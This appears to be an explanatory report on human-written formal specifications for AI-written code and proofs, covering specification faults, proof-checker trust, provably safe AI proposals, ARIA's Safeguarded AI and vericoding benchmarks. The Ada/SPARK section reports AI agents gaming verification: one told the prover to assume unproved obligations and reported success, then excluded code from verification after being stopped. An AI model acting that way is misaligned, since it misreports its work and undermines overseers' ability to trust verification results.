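# Human-written specifications for AI-written code and proofs

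## What is a formal specification, and what does a proof about code establish?

A formal specification states, in a language with exact rules, what a program must do but not how. Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification on every input it may receive, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. The field is decades old, but industry has made little use of it because the proofs took so much labour. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that verifying the 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, an operating-system core, took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years.

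AI systems now write proofs as well as programs, and they write programs faster than people can review them. Several researchers therefore propose that people write or approve the formal specification, while an AI system writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A proof checker (a small program that accepts or rejects proofs) would then check every step of the proof. The person responsible for the software would read the specification instead of the code.

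The arrangement works only as well as the specification matches the intent, meaning what the people responsible want the software to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. Plain language often leaves the intent ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. This could mean keeping a single 2, which returns [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which returns [1, 3, 4]. A formal specification has to specify which one is meant.

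### A small example

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses a search task to show how specifications go wrong. The function receives a sorted list of whole numbers and a value k, and returns the leftmost position of k, or −1 if k does not occur. Positions count from zero, so for the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and k = 20 the function should return 1.

The specification has two parts. The precondition describes what must hold of the inputs before the function runs: here, that the list never decreases from left to right, though values may repeat. The postcondition describes what must hold of the result afterwards: either it is −1 and k is nowhere in the list, or it is a position that holds k and no earlier position does. With a for the list, n for its length and r for the result:

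```
Precondition:
    for all i, j with 0 ≤ i < j < n:  a[i] ≤ a[j]

Postcondition:
    either  r = −1  and  for all i with 0 ≤ i < n:  a[i] ≠ k
    or      0 ≤ r < n  and  a[r] = k  and  for all i with 0 ≤ i < r:  a[i] ≠ k
```

The specification leaves the method open. A program that reads the list from left to right meets it, and so does a careful binary search, which looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. The specification also sets no requirement on speed, even if the intent includes one.

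Without the final condition, the one about earlier positions, the specification accepts any position that holds k, so for the sample list it accepts 1, 2 and 3. This specification is too weak because it accepts some wrong behaviour. A textbook binary search that stops at the first match it finds will look at the middle of the sample list, find a 20 there and return 2. That answer is wrong, but the program meets the weakened specification, and there can be a valid proof that it does.

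The same loose postcondition appears in a search function printed by Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, and there it need not be a mistake. Their function is called Find, and perhaps any match will do. So a specification is not too weak in itself, only too weak for a given intent. (Their code does in fact return the first match, but a caller who relies on the specification alone cannot count on that.)

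The opposite fault is a specification that is too strong, meaning that it rejects some right behaviour. Restoring the postcondition and changing ≤ to < in the precondition produces this fault. The list must now strictly increase, which forbids duplicates, so the sample list is no longer a valid input, although the intent plainly allows it. The obvious consequence is that other verified code cannot pass the function a list with repeats. A less obvious consequence is that the proof no longer covers such lists, so the function may do anything on them. The textbook binary search also satisfies this specification, since the only match in a list without repeats is the leftmost.

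A postcondition that is too strong tends to get noticed. Agarwal and colleagues show a version that omits the −1 case, which no program can meet when k is absent. Even correct code then fails to verify, and somebody has to find out why.

### Faithfulness

Both faults can be defined exactly by comparing two sets of pairs. Let R_I be the set of pairs (x, y) where x is an input the intent allows and y is an acceptable output for x. Let R_F be the corresponding set for the formal specification. The specification is faithful when R_F = R_I. It is too weak when R_F contains a pair that R_I lacks, such as the sample input with output 3. It is too strong when R_I contains a pair that R_F lacks, such as the sample input with output 1 once the precondition forbids duplicates. A specification can be both too weak and too strong, for different pairs.

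Successfully verifying a program p establishes that, for every input x the formal specification allows, the pair (x, p(x)) belongs to R_F. To conclude that p does what we wanted, we also need R_F to equal R_I, which nobody can check directly because nobody has R_I written out in full. Lahiri describes this as a missing oracle, since only the user can judge whether a specification is correct. Agarwal and colleagues use test cases instead. They collect valid and invalid inputs, along with right and wrong outputs, and check whether a candidate specification accepts and rejects the ones it should. Passing these tests is evidence that the specification matches the intent, and the evidence is stronger when the tests cover more of the edge cases.

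Much of the literature calls these faults unsoundness and incompleteness, but authors disagree about which is which. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts nothing that the intent rules out. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid implementation, and complete if it rejects the incorrect ones. The version that accepts any matching position is therefore unsound by Agarwal and colleagues' definition, but sound and incomplete by Lahiri's. To avoid confusion, this report uses "too weak" and "too strong" from here on.

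### Automatic verifiers and proof assistants

Dafny and Verus are automatic verifiers. Dafny is a programming language with specifications built in, and Verus adds them to Rust, a language for low-level software. In both, the programmer writes the precondition after "requires" and the postcondition after "ensures".

The official Verus guide starts with a function that multiplies a number by eight using 8-bit integers, which range from −128 to 127. Verus rejects the function until the author adds a precondition that keeps the input between −16 and 15, because inputs outside that range could overflow. A call with the input 20 then produces an error. Verus checks each function separately. It assumes the precondition when checking the function's body. At each call, it checks that the precondition holds and then assumes only the postcondition about the result, so code that calls the function can't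 rely on anything a loose postcondition leaves out.

The verifier translates the program and its specification into logical formulas whose solutions would be violations of the specification. It passes these to an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, usually Z3, which searches for values that make each formula true. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for every formula, no violation exists and the verifier accepts the code.

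Solvers often need hints, especially for loops. In the Dafny search function, the hint is that k does not occur at any position the loop has already passed. Much of "the proof" in such a tool consists of hints like this, and the AI system has to supply them along with the code.

Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are proof assistants, used by both mathematicians and programmers. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes the proofs they produce as checked exhaustively by software, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person or an AI system writes the proof, with as much automated help as they like. The assistant turns it into elementary steps, and a small component called the kernel checks each one. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that this design follows the de Bruijn criterion, which lets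 people trust a proof by relying on the small checker, however the proof was found.

Automatic verifiers give up some of this for convenience. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out that Verus does not check proofs itself. It relies on Z3 and on the translation into Z3's language, both of which are large bodies of code that change quickly. Dafny is in a similar position. Nezamabadi and colleagues note that nobody had proved its verifier or compiler correct, and that earlier work had found errors in both. Their paper provides verified replacements that cover part of the language.

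### What the checker checks, and what it takes on trust

A proof checker can verify that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement is the one somebody meant, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem and state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the lines as a well-formed statement, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake does no damage, because a false statement has no proof. If a mistake left the statement true but too weak, Lean would accept a proof of it.

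The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it seems to: the specification, the model of the machine or programming language, the checker, and whatever else the proof assumes. Each of these other than the specification has failed in documented ways.

The classic failure of a machine model involves a binary search that Jon Bentley proved correct, tested and published in *Programming Pearls*. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that it contained a bug, which Bloch had also put into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years. The program finds the middle of a list by adding the lower and upper positions and halving the sum. This is correct for mathematical integers, but the machine's integers stop at 2³¹ − 1, so on a list of about a billion elements the sum overflows and becomes negative. Bentley's proof assumed integers without a limit,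 and a mechanical checker that made the same assumption would have accepted it. Verus requires a proof that overflow cannot happen, so it would reject that line. The bug could not occur in the task as Agarwal and colleagues set it, because lists there have at most 200,000 elements.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives an unusually candid list of other assumptions. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware behaves as the model predicts, and that devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing. According to the page, anyone worried about the proof should worry about these assumptions first.

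That advice fits an April 2026 test of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. Its main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any data under one gigabyte. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that a Claude agent put the library through more than 105 million trial runs and found no memory errors in the verified code, but did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which had no specification and crashed on a 156-byte file that listed the size of its contents as several exabytes. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs need to run.

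Proof checkers also fail, though rarely. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel lacked a check, and that a week-old version of an independent checker accepted the same file because of a separate bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October Lean came with several additional checkers, including con-leche, which has its own machine-checked proof of consistency. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people turned to con-leche, as its creator recalls in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026).

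### Who does what

The proposed division of labour has three steps:

1. People write the formal specification, or approve one that a model has drafted.
2. An AI system writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A proof checker or automatic verifier accepts or rejects the result.

In Philipp's own project, AI agents wrote all the code and proofs for a set of verified checkers, and no human reviewed either. A human decided what to build and reviewed each specification, and the software environment then blocked the implementing agents from changing it. Lean has a tool called comparator for the same purpose. One party writes a trusted file with the theorem statements and leaves the proofs blank. A second party, who doesn't need to be trusted, returns a completed version. The tool then confirms that the statements match exactly, that the chosen proof checkers accept the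 proofs, and that the proofs use no unapproved assumptions. These measures stop tampering but don't catch errors that were in the specification from the start, a limitation Philipp concedes.

A bad proof, by contrast, does little harm. Kleppmann argues for letting language models write proofs on the grounds that it hardly matters if they produce nonsense, since the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Suppose a model writes the textbook binary search, the one that returns 2 for the sample list. There is no valid proof that this code meets the faithful specification, so, barring a bug in the checker, every attempt fails until the model changes the code, and only some computing time is lost. But if the specification accepts any matching position, a valid proof does exist. The model finds it, the checker rightly accepts it, and the wrong program goes into use marked as verified,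 with no mechanical step left that could catch the error.

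## What do the provably safe and guaranteed safe AI proposals ask humans to specify?

Two proposals extend this division of labour from ordinary programs to powerful AI systems and the machines they might control. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI run only as code that carries a proof of its own safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches, in which an AI system acts only with a checked safety guarantee relative to a model of the world. Both leave people responsible for the specification, which can be a few lines about one function or a mathematical definition of harm.

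### The argument for provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect to surpass the best humans at tasks such as hacking, persuasion and designing molecules. Their argument has roughly six premises:

1. Some AGIs will be hostile, or hostile people will control them. Training a model to behave well is no defence against someone who downloads an open model and alters it, so safety has to hold against an adversary.
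2. However intelligent a system is, it cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.
3. Proofs are hard to find but cheap to check. One checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python. People can trust the checker without trusting whatever found the proof.
4. People can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to state formal limits on what may happen in them.
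5. If a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AGI may find that way.
6. AI will soon be able to write the code and the proofs at the scale required.

They conclude that proof is the only path that guarantees control of AGI.

The step from "no proof" to "there must be a way to violate it" relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if safety can't be proved from the axioms, it fails in at least one of their models. Tegmark and Omohundro add that computers have finitely many states. If the axioms describe a finite machine completely, checking every state would yield either a proof or a violation.

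Failing to find a proof that a system is safe doesn't show that it is unsafe. A computer with one megabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000 possible states, and every proof of a system's safety might be too long for anyone to find. A proof also covers the device only as its axioms describe it. If the axioms leave out electrical faults, an attacker can violate a proven property by causing one.

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithms and knowledge, creating the specification, generating the code, and generating the proof. They want AI to do every step except the specification, which humans would create with AI help to make sure nothing desirable is missing. In 2023 they considered generating the code and the proof to be the hard steps.

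In these proposals, a neural network would learn how to do a task, and another AI would then extract what it had learned as ordinary code. That code would be deployed instead of the network, since the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which a tool analyzed a network that had learned to add, and wrote Python code for the algorithm it found. A proof in Dafny then established that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Addition is a convenient example because everyone agrees on what its specification should be.

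Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provable contract" for secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before it allows an action. Without a proof, a graphics processor would not run code and a drone would not fly. "Meta-contracts" would control how people create and change the other contracts, for example by setting a voting procedure. At the highest level, they might encode basic human values. People would therefore have to specify who may change the specifications, as well as what the machines may do.

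Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal starts with easier targets, such as computer security. They consider it quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But they also mention that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A launch system proven to respond only to the correct code would have met its specification throughout those years, even though the code was easy to guess.

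### World model, safety specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper by Tegmark, Omohundro and 15 others, divides a guarantee into three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Nobody needs to understand how the AI system works inside, as long as its outputs have to pass the verifier.

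A simplified version looks like this. The AI system proposes an action a, and the world model W assigns probabilities to the outcomes. The specification consists of a set H of harmful outcomes and a maximum acceptable probability δ. The verifier has to show that

```
W(H | a) ≤ δ
```

People have to decide on H and δ, and they need good reason to trust W. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to reflect the risks society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation.

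They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if somebody built it successfully, which is not the same as how feasible it is. These are their levels for the specification, with what each would require of people:

| Level | Safety specification | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate the system | Verdicts based on intuition |
| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | A plain-language text |
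| 3 | Hand-written formal statements of limited properties | A few formal statements |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks that have learned some of the concepts | The logic, and a way to teach the concepts |
| 5 | Many parts that AI drafts and humans audit | Approval of every part |
| 6 | Hand-written formal statements of comprehensive properties | A large body of formal statements |
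| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | Everything |

Approving AI-drafted specifications (level 5) ranks above writing a few by hand (level 3). This ranking assumes that people can audit the drafts effectively, but they may be worse at spotting a fault in a long draft than at writing a short specification themselves.

World models range from level 0 to level 5. At level 0, the assumptions are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 is a machine-learned model that people can test against human-made ones, and at level 3 human experts have fully audited the model. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world.

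The verifier has eleven levels. The lower ones are kinds of testing, including fuzzing, in which a program automatically searches for inputs that cause failures. Levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever. Level 8 adds a bound on how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and a proof that the probability is zero also qualifies. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough.

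### From one function to harm in the physical world

For a single function, people supply a precondition and a postcondition. The correct output of the search function from the previous section depends only on the list and the number k, so the person specifying it needs no model of the world beyond the programming language. Sometimes an existing program can serve as most of the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C to Rust, where the new program has to behave like the old one and avoid certain classes of security flaw. People still have to state which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do, and "behaves like" is harder to define when the two programs have different structures.

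A security property covers a whole system, and describing the attacker becomes a large part of the work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project to build verified software for running large language models as a service. The software has to isolate different customers' queries, which may share one graphics processor, and somebody has to decide what counts as isolation. For example, seL4's proof that secrets do not leak excludes leaks through timing, so a customer who worries about timing needs a different specification and a more detailed model of the hardware.

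Software can meet its specification and still allow harm in the physical world. DNA synthesisers assemble DNA to order, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building ones that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Suppose the specification requires the machine to refuse any order containing a sequence on a given list. People supply the list and define what counts as a match. The proof about the screening software then only has to cover comparisons between strings of letters, not biology. The machine may still accept a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

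Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious version, which would reject any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin and accept those with beneficial uses. Comparing strings can't determine which sequences to reject, because that depends on what the molecule does inside a body. The proof therefore needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. More generally, they distinguish input-output relations from input-outcome relations. The verifier can inspect a program's output, but the outcome happens later, in the world, and can be connected to the output only through a model.

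The model also has to be right. If W wrongly represents a dangerous sequence as harmless, W(H | a) is low, the inequality holds, and the verifier correctly approves the order. This has the same effect as a specification that is too weak, even if the definition of harm is flawless. People who approve the specification therefore also have to approve the biology in the model.

A specification that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would require a world model that covers the person receiving the advice and what they might do with it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. This avoids modelling the world but requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, which is difficult for black-box models.

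### Objections and replies

The proponents agree that harm is hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues call it a vague term with controversial edge cases, and they warn against replacing it with something easier to measure. A substitute may track harm well in ordinary circumstances but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for the substitute (Goodhart's law).

The proposals describe several ways to handle requirements that are hard to specify formally. One is to make the specification deliberately stricter than necessary, for instance by requiring that the AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world. This is safer but rules out a lot of useful behaviour. Another is to specify the whole system instead of its parts. For example, engineers can state formally what a safe car must do, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. AI systems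 could also help people write specifications by criticising drafts or finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the difficulty isn't unique to their approach, since most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should optimise for. That is true, but approaches that promise less, such as training a system without certifying that it is safe, can tolerate a worse definition.

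Another objection concerns the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Andrew Dickson points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Dickson argues that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biological harm in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The function of about 40 percent of human RNA is unknown, and the proof would also involve quantum chemistry. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that the proposal needs something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

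Omohundro's first reply to Dickson accepts most of the specific points but not the conclusion. Omohundro expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, along with AI systems that are much better at mathematics, and so considers the slow uptake of formal methods a poor guide to their future use. This answers a worry about how hard proofs are to produce better than it answers Dickson's worry about data, because mathematical skill alone isn't enough to find out what an unstudied molecule does in the gut.

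In a later exchange, Omohundro argues, more usefully, that proving something about a physical system doesn't always require simulating it. His example is a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. Its equation, m·d²x/dt² = −kx, implies that the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes. The weight can therefore never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, whatever starting position and speed gave it that energy. So a proof can sometimes work without exact starting conditions, but it still needs the equation, and nobody has one for most of what happens in a human body.

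Dalrymple and colleagues respond by putting the uncertainty into the model. For example, they would represent a person's behaviour as a set of possibilities and require the verifier to check every one. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This second argument is weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. A model accurate enough for the attack could still be too inaccurate for the proof.

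A proof about a model of the world may not hold in the world itself, even if the model is very good. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that "provably safe" AGI is feasible, partly because a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate in some domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those domains. They concede that even perfect physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells, which people have to learn from observation.

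Dalrymple and colleagues' most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps should do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, that is 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million, but about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand. The value of ε has to come from experiments and expert judgement, because the proof cannot supply it. The guarantee is therefore about as trustworthy as the evidence for the model, which is why they also want monitors that watch for signs that the model is wrong, with a backup system ready to take over.

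### Safeguarded AI and other programmes

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives its budget as £59 million. The original plan was to show that AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

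ARIA has changed its plan considerably. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for it because every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded expectations, so the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and verification. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and ends in late 2027.

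This move makes specifications easier to write, because a security property of software doesn't need a model of the human body or the economy. ARIA hasn't abandoned the harder kind, since Ammann's thesis still includes electricity grids and clinical trials, and specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. Part of the programme therefore funds tools that help people work out what they want, including when the knowledge is split among several parties, and that point out edge cases and hidden assumptions. Another part deals with who chooses the acceptable level of risk and how to combine the preferences of people who disagree about it.

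ARIA is spending £22 million on eight newer projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and the containment of AI agents. Keystone is also funded under the programme, through a 2026 call for security-critical components with machine-checked proofs of their key properties.

The precedent is HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, which showed about a decade ago that formal verification could make software meaningfully more secure. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA. DARPA has since funded work on AI through its ANSR programme, including *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), which applies the principles of classical safety assurance to systems that contain AI.

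*AI Security Priorities* (2026) also focuses mainly on security properties in its case for formal verification, which it ranks ninth in importance on its agenda for the field. Its examples include proving that an AI agent can only operate within approved systems, and that access controls limit what a process can read or write. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a small test of whether this is practical. With funding from a centre at the research organisation RAND, the software company Galois and Math, Inc. are trying to verify the roughly 1,200 lines of Linux code that set up a connection in WireGuard, a widely used system for private networking. WireGuard already has a protocol specification, so the project mainly tests how quickly AI can help produce the proof.

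## How much of the code and proof can AI systems now write?

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean having an AI system write both the code and the proof from a formal specification. The paper contrasts this with "vibe coding", where a model writes code from a plain-language description and the result may contain bugs.

One of their tasks asks for a function that adds two binary numbers. The specification represents a number as a list of digits with the lowest digit first, so [1, 1] stands for 3 and [0, 0, 1] stands for 4. The precondition is that both inputs contain only zeros and ones. The postcondition is that the result also contains only zeros and ones, and that its value is the sum of the two input values. The model receives this specification with blanks for the code and the proof, and the process then runs as a loop:

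1. The model fills in the blanks.
2. A script searches its answer for known ways of cheating. In Lean, for example, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, so a file can compile with nothing proved.
3. The verifier checks the completed file.
4. If either check fails, the model receives its failed attempt and the error messages and tries again, until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

Suppose the model's first program drops the final carry. For [1, 1] plus [1] it returns [0, 0], which is 0 instead of 4. The proof fails in the case where a carry is left over, and the error message shows the unproved equation. The model can then change the code, the proof or both.

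### Why the feedback suits search and reinforcement learning

With a reliable checker, a model can make up for a low success rate by trying many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

For p = 5 percent, this is about 40 percent after 10 attempts and 92 percent after 50. Repeated attempts help much less when a person has to work out which one was right, but here the checker does that. (Real attempts are not independent. The model learns from its errors, which helps, but some problems are beyond it however often it tries.)

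A proof assistant also allows search within a single proof. After each step it shows what remains to be proved, so a search program can try several next steps, continue with the promising ones and backtrack when they fail.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) explains that the reward in theorem proving usually depends only on whether the finished proof passes the proof checker. This makes training data easy to produce, because nobody has to grade the answers and a plausible but wrong proof gets no reward. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined this kind of training with search, and was part of the system that reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

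### From the 2025 benchmark to 2026

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. About half were new or newly translated from another language. They tested language models without special training and gave them five attempts on most tasks. The success rates were 27 percent in Lean, 44 percent in Verus and 82 percent in Dafny. Adding a plain-language description of the task made no significant difference.

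Part of the gap between the languages arises because Dafny's solver finds much of the proof itself, while in Lean the model has to supply more of it. The three sets also contain different tasks. Over 4,000 of the Lean specifications come from a collection with no counterpart in the other two, so the percentages are only a rough guide to which language is easiest.

By May 2026, Yao had got much better results in Lean on 423 of the tasks. GPT-5 had solved 22.5 percent of these in the original study. Yao first ran the newer GPT-5.4 through much the same loop, with its reasoning mode off, and it solved 24.6 percent. Yao then let the model reason before answering, see its earlier attempts, and search Lean's mathematical library for useful theorems. After these changes, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3 percent with ten calls to the model per task and 95.0 percent with 50.

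So most of the gain came from letting the model reason, look things up and retry. The ten-call run cost only about $65 for all 423 tasks, or roughly 26 cents per solved task, at list prices and assuming generous discounts for repeated text.

The fairer comparison for the 95 percent is about 31 percent, the share of the same 423 tasks that the nine models in the original study solved together. The original 27 percent also covers groups of tasks that Yao left out, whose specifications were translated automatically from plain language or Python. Yao concludes that the field needs harder benchmarks drawn from modern code. Most existing tasks require one function, while real software consists of many functions that have to work together.

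### Whole programs

lean-zip, the compression library described earlier, is a good example of a large program with a short specification. For data x under one gigabyte, its main theorem is

```
decompress(compress(x)) = x
```

People can understand this line without knowing any of the intricate code involved in compression. Its unverified archive reader crashed because, as kirancodes.me explains, it tries to reserve as much memory as the file's stated size calls for, whereas the standard unzip program first compares the stated size with the file's actual size.

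Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, tested whether an agent could build a complete program with no human help after the start. The program was an interpreter that reads and executes machine instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design. An agent running Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications, code and proofs in Rocq from the official descriptions of 47 instructions. A separate tool then translated the verified code into C++. The whole process took less than 30 minutes and used about 21 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

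The result was 2,848 lines of C++ and 1,859 lines of Rocq, of which 922 were specifications and proofs. Another 88 lines of unverified C++ connect the interpreter to the outside world. The program passed all 265 tests, and 12 hours of fuzzing with 98 million inputs caused no crashes.

The agent's specifications are quite detailed. For example, one instruction jumps to a new address and saves the return address. Its specification gives both addresses and requires that memory and all other registers stay the same. Without that last requirement, an interpreter could jump correctly while corrupting an unrelated register, and the proof would still succeed.

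But nobody reviewed these specifications, so the proofs show only that the interpreter matches the agent's reading of the manual. A language model also wrote the 265 tests and may have misread the manual in the same way. Fang and Xiong also assume that the Rocq-to-C++ translator is correct.

They repeated the task with Dafny, and the agent failed to finish within 30 minutes. It wrote 2,070 lines, but Dafny's solver kept timing out without indicating why, and the agent cycled through alternatives. In Rocq, by contrast, the agent could see exactly which goal remained when a proof failed. This result is the reverse of the benchmark results, where Dafny did best. One possible explanation is that automatic solvers help greatly with small tasks but give little guidance when a problem is too big for them. A single run with each tool is weak evidence for this.

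### Security software in Ada/SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) is the most informative study of what proofs miss. Philipp directed AI agents that wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language for high-integrity software. The roughly 78,000 lines of code include encryption algorithms, parts of the protocols behind secure web and remote-login connections, and a messaging client. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, proved 49,280 obligations, which are individual conditions such as "this position lies inside the list". About a tenth of these come from a data structure that a human wrote.

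The number of obligations matters less than what they cover. The proofs show that some components, including AES encryption and the SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions, compute the right result according to a mathematical model. For the newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, and for nearly all of the protocol code, they show only that the program has no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads outside a list, so this code could still compute the wrong result.

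Incorrect code from the AI agent passed GNATprove's checks at least twice. One case involved FrodoKEM, a quantum-resistant algorithm that comes in several sizes. The agent's code packed two bits of a message into each number, which is right for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. The code passed GNATprove and the official test cases for the smallest size, but the test cases for the larger sizes exposed the error.

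The other fault was in SSH, the protocol for remote login. The standard derives each encryption key by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them:

```
Standard:      HASH(K, H, X, session_id)
Agent's code:  HASH(K, X, H, session_id)
```

Every proof passed because no specification mentioned the order. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, also worked because that stage doesn't use the derived keys, but the first encrypted message failed. Independently written software was needed to reveal the mistake, because two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without error.

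GNATprove also cannot detect code that leaks secrets through timing. Philipp used separate tools to test for such leaks and required the agents' code to pass.

The agents also sometimes cheated. In an early version of another algorithm, an agent that couldn't prove some obligations told GNATprove to assume them, then reported success. Philipp noticed and prohibited this, but the agent later excluded pieces of code from verification instead. Philipp couldn't ban all exclusions because network code legitimately needs them, so a human had to keep checking.

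Philipp estimates that the approach reduced the human time required by a factor of 20 to 40, based on a single comparison using FrodoKEM. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable program and proof, while Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agents, which gives the factor of 40. Counting review and the time spent preparing instructions for the agents lowers the factor to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only, and the proof shows only that the code has no run-time errors, which is easier than proving that it implements the algorithm correctly.

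### One property for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, applied one simple property to a large amount of existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries are all in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes important open-source software.

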